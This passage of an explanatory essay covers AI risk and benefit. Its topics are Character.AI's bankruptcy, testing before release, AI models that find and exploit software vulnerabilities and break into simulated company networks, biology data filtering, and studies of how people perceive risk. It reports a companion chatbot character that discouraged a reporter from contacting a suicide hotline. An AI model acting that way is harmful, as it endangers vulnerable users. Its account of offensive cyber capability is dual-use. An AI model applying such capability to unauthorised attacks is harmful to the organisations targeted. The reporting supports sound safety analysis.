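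The lawsuits also came too late to affect some of the people who had launched the product. Google had rehired the founders in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia's lawsuit named both the founders and Google, so they still faced some legal risk, but the company the founders left behind had far less to lose. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million and liabilities in the same range, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Such a firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award.

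In early December 2026, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app and its models with a bid of just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Disney offered another $20 million, mainly for a licence to the technology. A judge still has to approve both sales, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

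The buyer plans to keep the service running, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) promises that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. State attorneys general told the court that the buyer's owners were undisclosed and that the contract did not bind the buyer to the existing privacy policies. One of the states' lawyers had said in October that they did not want the past to "start over with a new purchaser". The bankruptcy has hurt Character.AI's remaining investors, but the product may well continue under its new owner.

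### Risk, uncertainty and what a company can find out

Economists distinguish risk, where people know what can happen and roughly how likely it is (as insurers do with house fires), from uncertainty, where they don't know the odds and may not know everything that can happen. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) argues that generative AI mostly involves uncertainty. Rules for managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. The paper recommends rules for particular uses, along with insurance and ways to compensate victims.

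The argument fits some of what happened with companion chatbots. When Character.AI launched, nobody could have known how likely months of conversation with a devoted artificial character were to harm a lonely teenager, because hardly any teenager had had such conversations. But some users of a popular service were certain to be suicidal, and Character.AI advertised itself as safe for users aged 13 and over. Before launch, a tester could have posed as a suicidal teenager to see how the chatbot responded.

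Reporters did something similar soon after Garcia sued. Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that they found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged a reporter from contacting a suicide hotline. Users create the characters, so the company could not have examined each one before launch. But it could have tested how its underlying model responded to a suicidal user, whatever character it was playing, and then searched for dangerous characters as people added them.

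Whether a company knows about a danger therefore depends partly on how hard it looks. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise do $300 million of harm, which the company could then prevent cheaply. On average the test prevents $30 million of harm. A company that bears 10% of the harm would save only $3 million, so it skips the test, while one that bears half would save $15 million and runs it. Making a company pay for harm can help even before anyone knows about the danger, because it gives the company a reason to look, but only if the company suspects there may be something to find.

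Some problems appear only when many people use a product over a long period, which is an argument for releasing it and then monitoring it for dangers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtle changes in behaviour. If companions do relieve loneliness, delaying their release to look for dangers also leaves lonely people without that help for longer.

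The case for testing before release is that the people harmed by an untested product have not agreed to the risk, and compensation cannot restore a life. Garcia's lawyers argue that Character.AI and Google used the public, including minors, as test subjects for a product they knew was probably dangerous, according to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* Monitoring was also slow at Character.AI, which decided to end open-ended chats for minors about 20 months after Setzer's death.

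Testing first is clearly better for dangers that someone has already thought of, such as flattery and suicidal users. Companies would have lost very little by delaying a few weeks to test for them. For dangers that nobody has thought of, a company has to learn from real use, but it can start with a small number of adults and measure how they are doing as well as whether they like the product.

The test group must still be large enough to reveal a rare harm. Suppose an update raises the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%. By a standard calculation, an A/B test would need about 1.1 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change within a week. Around 165 more people in the test would show these signs because of the update. If OpenAI released it to all 800 million users instead, 120,000 more people would show them.

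OpenAI has enough users to run a test like this on less than 0.3% of them. A start-up with 10,000 users cannot run one, so it has to rely on testers who pose as vulnerable users, and on keeping children out until it knows more.

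## Computer security and biology: one ability with two uses

Developers and most of their users did not want the accidents described so far. Computer security and biology also carry a risk of misuse, which a developer cannot prevent by making the product more reliable. An ability with both beneficial and harmful uses is called a *dual-use capability*.

Finding flaws in software is a clear example. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never allowed, such as hand over customers' records. Whoever finds one can report it so that the program's developers can write a patch, a correction that users install. The finder can also write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Patches and exploits both depend on finding the vulnerability first, so a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities helps people write either one.

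### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

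Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without help, and say the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Anthropic could therefore hardly have avoided the dangerous skill without making the model worse at programming, which is a large part of what its customers pay for. This is the main reason value and danger rise together in computer security.

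The benefit and the danger had not always risen at the same speed. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding and fixing flaws but hardly ever managed to exploit them, so for a while defenders could get most of the benefit with little of the danger. Anthropic had described this gap only a month before it announced Mythos Preview, which closed it. Given flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

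Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic chose this approach because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and because it expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to have similar models before long. It wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws before then.

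In October 2026 Anthropic widened access by letting security professionals apply for one of three tiers, which include a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and filters that block fewer requests. Anthropic checks who the customer is because a request to look for flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. If ten out of 10,000 such requests came from attackers, a filter that stopped 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the rest would block nine malicious requests and about 500 legitimate ones. Vetting customers avoids many of these wrongful blocks, but it favours large, established organisations over volunteers who maintain small programs.

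### Breaking into a simulated company

The best public measurements of what such models can do in an attack come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI said at the time that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

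AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences, and the builders did not plant a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being told how. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

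| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. An attacker can manage with a much lower rate, so these models are already far too reliable for their failures to protect anyone.

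Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the most recent patches. A setup error also let the models reach internal services that they should have reached only after earlier steps, although they still had no login details. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on.

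The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports, and better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on it. A company that has configured its systems carefully but has nobody monitoring them should be worried, though an alert security team would give it less reason to be, at least until AISI tests the models against active defenders.

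The same run would be valuable to the company under attack. Firms already pay specialists to break into their networks and report how they did it. At $168 per run, even a small firm could repeat the test whenever it made an important change. This service differs from a crime in who ordered it and whether anyone fixes the weaknesses afterwards.

OpenAI handles the danger differently from Anthropic. It classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It nevertheless sells the model to the public and relies on safeguards to block dangerous requests. AISI's results don't apply to the model with those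 safeguards on, so the danger to the public depends on how well the safeguards work.

Attackers are already using AI. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement, and the figure does not show which models attackers used.

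### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone repairs it. The May 2026 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Nobody had yet dealt with most of the serious flaws it found there.

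| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Checked and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, partly because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic also says that several maintainers were overwhelmed and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, using another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

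AI can both find software flaws and patch them. In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. People still have to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else, and users then have to install it, and faster models don't shorten those steps much.

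This makes the defenders' head start shorter than it looks. By convention, someone who finds a flaw keeps it secret for up to 90 days while the developers write a patch, and for about 45 more while users install it, which is roughly four and a half months in total. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to five months on a set of narrow security tasks. AISI cautions that this lag may not hold for jumps as large as Mythos Preview's. If it does, repairing one flaw in the usual way could use up the whole head start. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

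The order in which people get access also matters because repair has a value tail of its own, with most of the protection coming from the last flaws repaired. Suppose an attacker finds five of a program's original flaws at random. If the defenders have repaired half of all the flaws, the chance that at least one of the attacker's five still works is 97%. If they have repaired 90%, it is 41%, and at 99% it is 5%. Defenders who use a model first face a lower risk than this, because an attacker with the same model will tend to find flaws they have already fixed. This advantage shrinks when a stronger model arrives and finds flaws that the earlier one missed.

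Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the end, though attackers may gain first if AI companies release their models carelessly. They compare this to the arrival of fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security researchers had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The comparison is encouraging for software that its owners keep up to date, but less so for old hospital equipment or factory controllers, whose owners may never install a patch.

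### Weaknesses found before anyone depends on the software

Defenders do best when they find a weakness early. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026 Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

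Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving the strength therefore reduces the work by far more than half. A key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps to break, while one with 64 bits takes about 2^64, roughly 18 billion billion times fewer.

Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so attackers could not use the discovery, and it kept others from adopting a weak standard. If researchers had found the weakness ten years after banks and governments adopted HAWK, those institutions would have had to replace it everywhere while attackers worked on breaking it. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that discoveries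 by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, are a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Unlike HAWK, many of those systems are already in use.

AI can also help developers rule out whole classes of flaw. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). A computer can check each proof step by step. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs that would have made the property false. Such work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

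Proofs give defenders an advantage that patching cannot. Someone who patches has to find nearly all the flaws, because an attacker needs only one. A proof rules out every flaw of a certain kind at once, including those that a stronger model might have found later. John Wentworth had named proofs of correctness as one of the methods engineers use when patching is not enough. Few engineers used them, mainly because of their cost. But a proof guarantees only what it states. For one library, Claude proved that simple test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not rule out memory errors on larger inputs, or other kinds of flaw.

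### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of a biology model

If a developer removed everything about software flaws from a model's training data, the model would program poorly. In biology, developers can leave out some of the most hazardous knowledge with less loss, because it concerns a narrow subject that most users never need.

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter in a long stretch of genetic code. This teaches it which sequences are typical of living things and so helps researchers judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. Brixi, Durrant, Ku and colleagues (2025) report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes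 people, animals and plants.

The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2 predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly and was little better than chance at judging how mutations affect their proteins. It still did very well on human genes, such as BRCA1, in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. But the model is also of little use to someone studying the excluded viruses to make a vaccine, so the exclusion removed some of the value along with the danger. The effect is also not permanent. Anyone can download Evo 2, and *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training restored part of the missing ability.

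*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with language models. The researchers trained several models of the same size from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text filtered to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents with a quick search for suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to discard. The filtering increased the computing needed for training by less than 1%.

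The filtered models scored little better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology, but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They also resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. By that measure, filtering was more than ten times as durable as safeguards added after training, which often only train a model not to use information it still contains.

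The main limit of filtering is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given, for example through a search tool. The models tested were also small by current standards. A more capable model might infer some of the information removed from its training data, and tests on small models cannot show whether it would. The general tests might also miss a loss that mattered only to specialists in infectious disease.

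Even so, filtering costs little compared with the harm it can prevent. Suppose training costs $100 million, filtering adds $1 million, and the filtering prevents $50 million of expected harm without affecting sales. In the earlier model of a developer's choice, a developer that bears only 2% of the harm breaks even by filtering. Filtering wouldn't attract customers, but it would put off hardly any.

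### Slowing the dangerous and speeding the protective

Filtering a model's training data and giving defenders early access are small examples of *differential technological development*, a policy the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). A society following it would try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, rather than change the pace of technology as a whole. The order matters because having a vaccine before a new virus appears can prevent a pandemic that the same vaccine could only shorten if it arrived two years later.

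The main objection to the proposal dates back to 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought military science could be kept secret for perhaps five years. The economist Matt Clancy quotes him in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), a study of whether faster science is still desirable, and gives a partial answer. If very powerful AI might soon bring new defences, delaying a dangerous technology by even a few years could be worth a lot, and von Neumann seems to have thought a delay of that length feasible.

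A single technology can also belong on both lists. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) recommends differential development, but notes that an AI far more capable than people might either destroy humanity or protect it from every other threat. McAleese guesses that each further year of alignment work would lower the danger from such an AI by about one percentage point. A year's delay is then worthwhile if the other threats the AI could have prevented add less than one percentage point of risk in that year. Natural threats such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 points, but engineered viruses might add far more. In that case, the advice to slow dangerous technologies conflicts with the advice to speed up protective ones, because both apply to the same AI.

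The case of Mythos Preview supports von Neumann's view. Its ability to attack came out of general work on coding and reasoning, and a committee reviewing that work in advance would have had little reason to class it as weapons research. The proofs for the 123 libraries and the filtered models are evidence against his view, because both give protection or ordinary usefulness with little help to an attacker. They are also more specific than the work behind Mythos Preview. People can judge whether a particular dataset, tool or release is dangerous or protective much better than they can judge a whole field of research, and better still once someone has tested it.

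### Weighing the benefits of science against engineered pandemics

If nobody can separate the benefits of faster science from its dangers, the remaining question is whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates this for biology. Many researchers expect that science and AI will eventually let small groups engineer viruses more deadly than natural ones, and Clancy calls the years after that point the "time of perils". The study compares people's total welfare if science continues as usual with their total welfare if it stops for a year. The pause delays the time of perils by a year, but it also leaves everyone who comes later with somewhat lower income and worse health.

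A simplified version of the calculation gives nearly the same answer as the full one. A parent is about to have a child, who will be born just as the time of perils begins, and who will later have a child in turn. Both lives have the same value, U. Each year of the perils brings an extra probability d of dying in an engineered pandemic. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so one extra year of danger costs 2dU. The benefits of science take decades to arrive, so only the grandchild receives them. They raise the value of that life by a fraction x through higher income and a fraction y through better health. The year of science is worth having if

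2dU < (x + y)U

and the break-even danger is therefore d* = (x + y)/2.

To find x, Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. Welfare rises with the logarithm of income, on a scale where a healthy year of life today is worth 2, so the gain is 0.0025/2, or about 0.125%. For y, life expectancy had been rising by 0.338 years annually and reached 72.8 years in 2019, and Clancy credits science with 56% of the rise. Science's share is therefore about 0.19 years, or 0.26% of a life. The average of x and y is about 0.19%.

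The full model includes population growth, a more realistic account of health, and a discount for the growing chance that past trends stop holding. In Clancy's preferred version, the break-even danger is 0.12% a year, which is an average of almost 10 million extra deaths every year in a world of 8 billion people.

Estimates of the actual danger come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated and forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and the rest were subject-matter experts. The table gives their median probabilities that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

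| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

From forecasts like these, Clancy infers that faster science adds between 0.002% (superforecasters) and 0.04% (experts) to each person's annual risk of dying, or 160,000 to 3.2 million deaths a year on average. Even the experts' figure is only a third of the break-even level, so faster science is worth the risk by either estimate if the worst outcome is a terrible pandemic from which civilisation recovers. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

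The result changes once Clancy includes pandemics that end civilisation, because these also destroy everything that would have come afterwards. The experts' estimate of that danger is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, using the experts' figure, faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. If this break-even value rises in proportion as the risk falls, it would be 14,000 years or more with the superforecasters' figure. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare should then want faster science if the superforecasters are right, but not if the experts are.

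Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological threats, and people may enter that field because they already consider the danger large. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, which is weak evidence that they can estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The tournament also took place in 2022, before AI models could do much of a scientist's work, so neither group could take account of what has happened since.

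Clancy's figures are averages for all of science, but the danger is unlikely to be spread evenly across it. If 1% of research created 90% of the danger, a society that gave up that 1% would keep nearly all the benefits and a tenth of the risk. On the experts' estimate, the future would then have to be worth nearly 1,000 years of present welfare, instead of 100, before faster science did more harm than good. But funders would have to recognise the dangerous 1% before paying for it, and von Neumann thought they could not.

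## Do beneficial technologies tend to be the dangerous ones?

Value and danger rise together in computer security, but AI weather forecasting is valuable and has added little danger so far. Finding out which pattern is more common requires comparing many technologies by how much good and harm each does.

In the best-known attempt, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk society accepts in return for a given benefit. He assumed that people had already reached an acceptable balance between the two by trial, error and correction, so he could infer it from accident records.

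### Starr's third-power relation

Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure. If a million people each spend 100 hours a year on a sport and ten of them die doing it, the risk is one death per ten million hours. He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For voluntary activities such as hunting, he used what the average participant spent on the activity. For "involuntary" ones, which people can hardly avoid, he estimated what the activity was worth to them, for example how much electricity adds to a person's income.

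Among the activities he plotted, risk rose with roughly the third power of benefit, so an activity worth twice as much carried about eight times the risk. Miners' accident rates seemed to rise with their wages in the same way. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones.

If AI followed such a steep relation, its most valuable uses would be far more dangerous than the rest. But Starr's method relies on accident records, which cover only disasters that have already happened, so it misses much of the risk tail. If most of a technology's expected harm comes from a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years, the technology will look safe in these records until that catastrophe happens.

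### Otway and Cohen's re-analysis

Six years later, Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data. Starr had been cautious about his results, but others were starting to treat them almost as laws of human behaviour.

| Data | Starr's exponent | Refitted exponent | Refitted rise in risk when benefit doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages | about 3 | about 1 | 2 times |
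| Voluntary activities | about 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary activities | about 3 | about 6 | 64 times |

The result for miners changed because Otway and Cohen stopped counting the whole wage as payment for danger. They subtracted $2 an hour, their estimate of what a miner who faced no danger would earn. Suppose miners earn $2.50 an hour at one mine and $4.00 at another that has four times as many accidents. The second wage is 1.6 times the first, and 1.6³ is about 4.1, so accidents seem to rise with the cube of the wage. But the payment for danger is 50 cents at the first mine and $2.00 at the second. It is also four times as high, so accidents rise in proportion to it.

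Even the corrected figure probably overstates how much of the wage is payment for danger. Otway and Cohen cite wage-setting guides in which danger accounts for at most 10% of pay, which would be 40 cents of the $4.00. Large coal mines also generally paid better than small ones, although the small ones had more accidents. Connolly and Mazur added other kinds of mining and data from various US states, and concluded that the figures did not justify inferring any relation.

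The exponent of 6 for involuntary activities rests on only three points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Moving one of them can change the curve completely, and the position of electric power is very uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen based their estimate on the output of the utility industry and got about $100.

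The thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks is no more reliable. The refitted curves cross, so the size of the gap depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured. Starr's relation is also cubic, so a tenfold error in benefit becomes a thousandfold error in risk. If Starr had overstated every involuntary benefit by the factor separating the two figures for electricity, correcting the error would remove the gap. People may well tolerate more danger from things they choose, but these data are not good enough to estimate how much more.

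Starr also observed that car travel had become less deadly per hour as more people took it up. He suggested that its risk had settled near the risk of dying from disease, which people might use to judge what risk is acceptable. Otway and Cohen replied that incomes had risen about fourfold while participation in car travel rose about sevenfold, so perhaps more people could afford cars. Under either explanation, driving became safer as it spread, so a technology can become more valuable and less dangerous over time even if valuable technologies are, on average, more dangerous than others.

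### The technologies that survive

Better data might still show a positive correlation. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes a reason to expect one but does not test it. Very beneficial activities may be safe or dangerous, but society would probably ban an activity that had little benefit and a high risk. Among the activities that remain, risk and benefit would tend to rise together.

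A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Each of many imaginary technologies gets a random benefit and a random risk between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and neither number affecting the other. The correlation between them, which can range from −1 to 1, is zero. Society then keeps only the half whose benefit exceeds their risk.

| Benefit | Average risk before the selection | Average risk among those kept |
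|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A technology with a benefit of 0.1 survives only if its risk is below 0.1, while one with a benefit of 0.9 survives at any risk below 0.9. Among the survivors, the average benefit is 2/3, the average risk is 1/3, and each has a variance of 1/18. The average of benefit times risk is 1/4, so the covariance is 1/4 − (2/3 × 1/3) = 1/36. Dividing 1/36 by 1/18 gives a correlation of 0.5.

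If society were stricter and kept only technologies with a benefit more than twice their risk, the average risk of the technologies it kept would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, but the correlation would still be 0.5. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation how careful society has been.

In this example, useful technologies are no more dangerous than useless ones until society starts rejecting some of them. A new product with a benefit of 0.1 has an expected risk of 0.5, the same as any other new product, because society has not yet had a chance to reject it. Someone who saw only the surviving technologies and assumed that the correlation among them held for all technologies would expect that product to be almost harmless. Many AI products are new enough for this mistake to matter.

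Researchers can't tell whether the link between benefit and danger is a law or a selection effect without including technologies that society banned or abandoned, and these hardly appear in statistics like Starr's. Economic models that assume damage grows with productivity therefore need better support than a correlation among surviving technologies. Computer security provides a specific reason for such a link, but that reason may not apply to other fields.

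### How people judge risk and benefit

Society can reject a technology as too dangerous only if people notice the danger. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The risks that participants perceived had little systematic relation to the benefits they perceived. Participants generally thought current risks were too high, which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. But they would have accepted more risk where the benefit was larger, so they seem to have agreed with Starr that a larger benefit can justify a larger risk.

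Many later studies found that people tend to see more beneficial things as less risky. They tend to rate vaccines as very beneficial and not very risky, for instance, and cigarettes as very risky and not very beneficial. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that these judgements depended on how much a person liked the thing they were judging. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will tend to think it dangerous and not very useful. Finucane and colleagues use the term *affect heuristic* for this reliance on a general good or bad feeling instead of weighing risks and benefits separately.

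In one experiment, 54 students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. Some students had about five seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the time limit and 0.07 without. These results fit the theory, but each group had fewer than 30 students, so the figures for single items are very uncertain.

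Their other experiment told people about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about each, and rated them again.

| What the text emphasised | Predicted effect | Average change |
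|---|---|---|
| High risk | Lower perceived benefit | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Higher perceived benefit | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Lower perceived risk | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Higher perceived risk | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The prediction failed for texts that emphasised low benefit. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefits may not stir much feeling, or that participants may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. They also point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People might be using some other kind of reasoning.

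If society does reject technologies whose risks exceed their benefits, then learning that a surviving technology is riskier than expected is some reason to think it is also more beneficial. Participants instead lowered their estimate of a technology's benefit when they learned it was riskier. This habit could also make society worse at rejecting harmful technologies, because people who enjoy a product may underrate its dangers and keep using it.

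### Opinions about AI

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in opinions about AI. In the study, 1,100 people in Germany each rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars or making medical diagnoses. Across topics, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.52, so people tended to see the riskier topics as less useful. Across people, it was −0.64, so those who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it.

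The correlation of −0.52 does not mean that useful AI is safe, because many of the statements describe harms, such as criminals misusing AI, rather than products. Hardly anyone will call a harm useful, so these statements make the correlation more negative whatever people think of actual AI products.

A follow-up, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compares these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. The ratings in the table run from −100 to 100.

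| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 35 | 19 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5 | 15 |
| Perceived risk of AI driving cars | 36 | −11 |
| Perceived benefit of AI driving cars | 22 | 55 |
| Correlation of risk and benefit across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |

The experts connected risk and benefit much less closely, perhaps because they knew enough about particular uses to judge the two separately. Their lower risk ratings could still be wrong. Most of the roughly 450 AI researchers invited did not take part, and people who choose to work on AI probably like it more than most people do.

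Brauner and colleagues also warn that their choice of topics could create a false correlation. In the earlier example with random benefits and risks, suppose a researcher keeps only the technologies whose benefit and risk add up to more than 1, because technologies that are neither useful nor dangerous make uninteresting survey questions. This selection changes the correlation from zero to exactly −0.5. Creating a correlation through the choice of cases is known as Berkson's paradox. Brauner and colleagues think selection is less of a problem for the correlations across people.

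The ratings are a poor guide to actual harm. Members of the public gave a risk score of 61 to an AI that knows everything about them and only 42 to an AI that destroys humanity. They thought the second was less likely, which may explain its lower score. But the question asked about risk to the respondent personally, and the answers do not show how each person combined the probability of an event with its severity.

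### The missing ranking

Nobody seems to have ranked AI uses by both measured value and measured harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on the probability and severity of 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody took further precautions. These figures are the experts' estimates, not measurements of harm, and the experts did not rate benefits. Some of the categories, such as competition between AI developers, also aren't uses of AI whose value could be rated.

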